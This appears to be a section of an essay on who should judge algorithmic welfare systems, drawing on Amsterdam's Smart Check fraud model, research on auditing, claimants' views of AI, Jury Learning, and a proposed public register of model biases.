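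Some audits are less independent. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, distinguish audits by a company's own staff, by contractors, and by people with no contract with the company. They describe two cases in which contractors audited hiring software, one for pymetrics and one for HireVue. Pymetrics marketed its audit as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue made readers sign a nondisclosure agreement to see its audit report, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the audit.

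Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed 10 leaders in algorithm auditing and surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. They recommend mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a way to evaluate the auditors. They also want companies to tell people when an algorithm is judging them, collect reports of real harm, and involve the people most likely to be harmed in the audits.

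These rules would expose the worst conflicts of interest, but as long as companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points out that this has compromised auditors in other industries. More fundamentally, an audit compares a system with a standard that somebody has to write. An honest auditor who applied Amsterdam's own fairness measure would have passed the reweighted model before the pilot. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) expects traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital to shape the field.

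### The people being scored

Sandra Harding and other standpoint theorists argue that people at the bottom of an institution often see things about it that the people who run it miss. A welfare recipient has to know how caseworkers think, while a caseworker can do the job without knowing what it is like to lose a month's benefits. Harding recommends starting research from the problems in disadvantaged people's lives, because that brings out assumptions that everyone else shares and so never questions. She doesn't claim that disadvantaged people are always right.

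Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked Americans and Britons whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide welfare claims, if the AI was faster but wrongly rejected more people. Answers ran from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Welfare claimants' answers averaged almost 6 points lower than other people's in both countries.

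The researchers also had each group guess the other's answers. In the British study, which paid people for accurate guesses, claimants were off by an average of 0.9 points, which could be chance. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits made no detectable difference. In the US study, both groups were wrong by similar amounts, so the evidence that claimants understand others better comes mainly from Britain. Both studies suggest that officials shouldn't rely on their own idea of what claimants want.

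Philosophers have questioned whether science can be objective and whether it should try to be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains. Helen Longino argues that objectivity belongs more to communities than to individuals, and depends on how communities handle criticism. Her four conditions for objectivity are also a useful test of whether a consultation was genuine.

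| Longino's condition | In Amsterdam |
|---|---|
| There are recognized places for criticism | Welfare recipients had an official council |
| Criticism changes what people do | The city dropped some inputs but not the project |
| Critics and those they criticize share public standards | Officials asked whether the model was biased, while the council asked whether it was justified at all |
| People get a hearing whatever their status, though not every opinion counts equally | De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the council |

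Consultation can easily become a formality. In Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, the city lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and thanks the council for "valuable input", but leaves out that the council wanted the project stopped.

The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. A year later the city created a successor under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The new council can give advice on any part of welfare policy, and the city must consider it if it arrives on time. But the city's executive appoints the members, and people whose terms on the old council have ended can't join. The official reason is to give others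 a turn, which may be true, but the rule also keeps out the people with the most experience of challenging the city over an algorithm.

Welfare recipients can judge some questions about a model without the expertise they are commonly said to lack. The council needed no knowledge of machine learning to make its serious point about the 3% fraud rate. At that rate, a model that catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants flags about four honest people for each fraud it catches. The city could fairly answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

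Disagreement within a group is a harder problem. When the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, the British participants' answers typically varied by about 29 points, around five times the average gap between claimants and non-claimants. So many claimants were more favorable to AI than the typical non-claimant. Nobody can speak for all claimants, and a council of a dozen people may attract those with the strongest views.

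### Choosing whose labels a model follows

Disagreement also affects the labels that models learn from. Developers usually have several people label each example and keep the majority's answer, so a minority can be outvoted every time. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that makes developers choose openly whose answers count.

"Jury Learning" describes a system that learns to predict how each annotator would label a new example. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women, a quarter of them Black. The system picks annotators who match that makeup, predicts their ratings and combines them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same makeup to reduce the effect of chance in the selection.

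Suppose 30% of white annotators and 80% of Black annotators would call a certain comment toxic. If the annotators are 74% white and 26% Black, the share who call it toxic is

0.74 × 30% + 0.26 × 80% = 43%,

so the majority lets it stand. On a jury that is half white and half Black, the share is 55%, and the comment comes down.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging comments, and could analyze 16 of them. The annotators in the original data were 74% white. The share of people who weren't white was 2.9 times as large on the moderators' juries, which changed an average of 13.6% of the decisions. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave more seats to groups that the sample comments attacked. The researchers' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with 41% less error than a standard model.

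The method doesn't settle who should choose the jury. The researchers acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they recommend publishing each jury's makeup so that people can object to it, as lawyers can in US courts when the other side excludes jurors for improper reasons. Because the jurors are simulations, they can't ask for more information or say that the system shouldn't exist. The method suits questions of judgment, such as whether a comment is offensive, but a vote can't settle questions of fact, such as whether an applicant has a hidden bank account.

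### Elected bodies and courts

If setting a cutoff means weighing harms to different people, it resembles other political decisions, and there is a good case for leaving it to people voters can remove from office. In Amsterdam, however, city council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work on it and in the same month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked for a decision. Still, political accountability had an effect. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased model, and that other parties would have been right to criticize him.

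But most voters will never apply for welfare, so a government that followed public opinion exactly would mostly be following people the model would never score. In the representative US sample surveyed by Dong and colleagues, about a fifth of participants were claimants, so the average answer was only about 1 point from the non-claimants' average but nearly 5 points from the claimants'.

Courts can protect a minority from the majority, though usually only after someone has suffered harm and found the means to sue. In 1984, a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a single mother of three, after a neighbor who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court, but the country's welfare investigators kept their broad powers.

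These groups should share the decision. Specialists are best placed to measure a model's errors, and outsiders should repeat the measurements. An elected body should decide which errors are acceptable, after hearing the people who will be scored and answering their objections in public. It should do this before anyone builds the model, while the project is still easy to stop.

### A public register of biases

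Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public register to track biases in language models. Independent auditors would give every model the same indirect tests, such as those for word associations and dialect, and publish the results so anyone could see whether new models were more or less biased. The register would also cover less familiar biases, such as judging people's character by their faces.

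The researchers want the results to have consequences, and they borrow ideas from other industries. Governments could set standards that tighten over time, as they do for refrigerators, or keep heavily biased models out of high-stakes uses. They could also tax models according to how biased and how widely used they are, or make developers share liability with the companies that use them. The researchers also want auditors to have access to versions of a model from each stage of training, which would help them find where a bias comes from. One of the researchers, Lehr, owns part of Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models. The paper discloses this and says Cangrade didn't fund it and doesn't expect to profit from it.

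Studies now use different prompts and scores, so a shared set of tests would make it much easier to compare models over time. But developers could train their models to pass those tests. A low score on the register would also be weak evidence about a particular use, since the same language model can favor Black candidates when names signal their race and disfavor them when dialect does. A tax needs a single number for a model's bias, and none exists. The register would be most useful for deciding what to test next.

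Someone independent would also have to keep it up to date. The Netherlands already has a government Algorithm Register, and Smart Check's entry there, *Researchworthiness*, shows the risk of letting a system's owner write its description. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot. The entry marks the model as out of use, but still says that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

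### Six criteria, applied to Amsterdam

Whoever judges a model also needs to decide what to look for. The table applies six criteria to Smart Check.

| Criterion | Question | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the model find more problems than caseworkers while flagging fewer people? | The failure in the pilot, which earlier tests had missed |
| Construct validity | Do the labels capture what "worth investigating" is supposed to mean? | Labels that, as the city admitted, depended on subjective interpretation |
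| Distribution of errors | Which groups does the model wrongly flag? | The early bias by nationality, and the bias against parents if anyone had looked |
| Benefit to those scored | Are applicants better off? | More investigations, with hardly any improvement in finding real problems |
| Ability to contest | Can people find out why the model flagged them and correct a mistake? | Delayed payments or other harm that an appeal would come too late to prevent |
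| The option of not building | Is the problem serious enough, and is there a better solution? | The council's objection that the model was out of proportion to the amount of fraud |

Schwartz and colleagues write that trustworthy AI depends on whether a system does what its makers claim, as well as whether it is biased. Amsterdam could find out whether Smart Check met both conditions only by trying it on live applications, because its earlier tests had suggested that the model was accurate and fair. A trial in which the scores had no effect on applicants would have been safer.

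The right to contest a decision is important but can't replace the other criteria. Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that people could appeal a rejection. They believed this, but it made no significant difference to how willing they were to accept AI.

Asking about benefit could have led to a different project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly flagged might only get an unnecessary letter.

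The option of not building Smart Check deserved serious consideration in March 2022, before the city had run its first bias test. Considering it doesn't require giving up algorithms altogether, which Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) called neither possible nor desirable, citing uses such as checking whether drivers have paid for parking.

Deciding not to use a model can also harm people. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that going back was "a bit like no decision". The same six criteria apply to the caseworkers' decisions. The city promised a report on bias in those decisions but, according to the Pulitzer Center, had postponed it several times by mid-2025.
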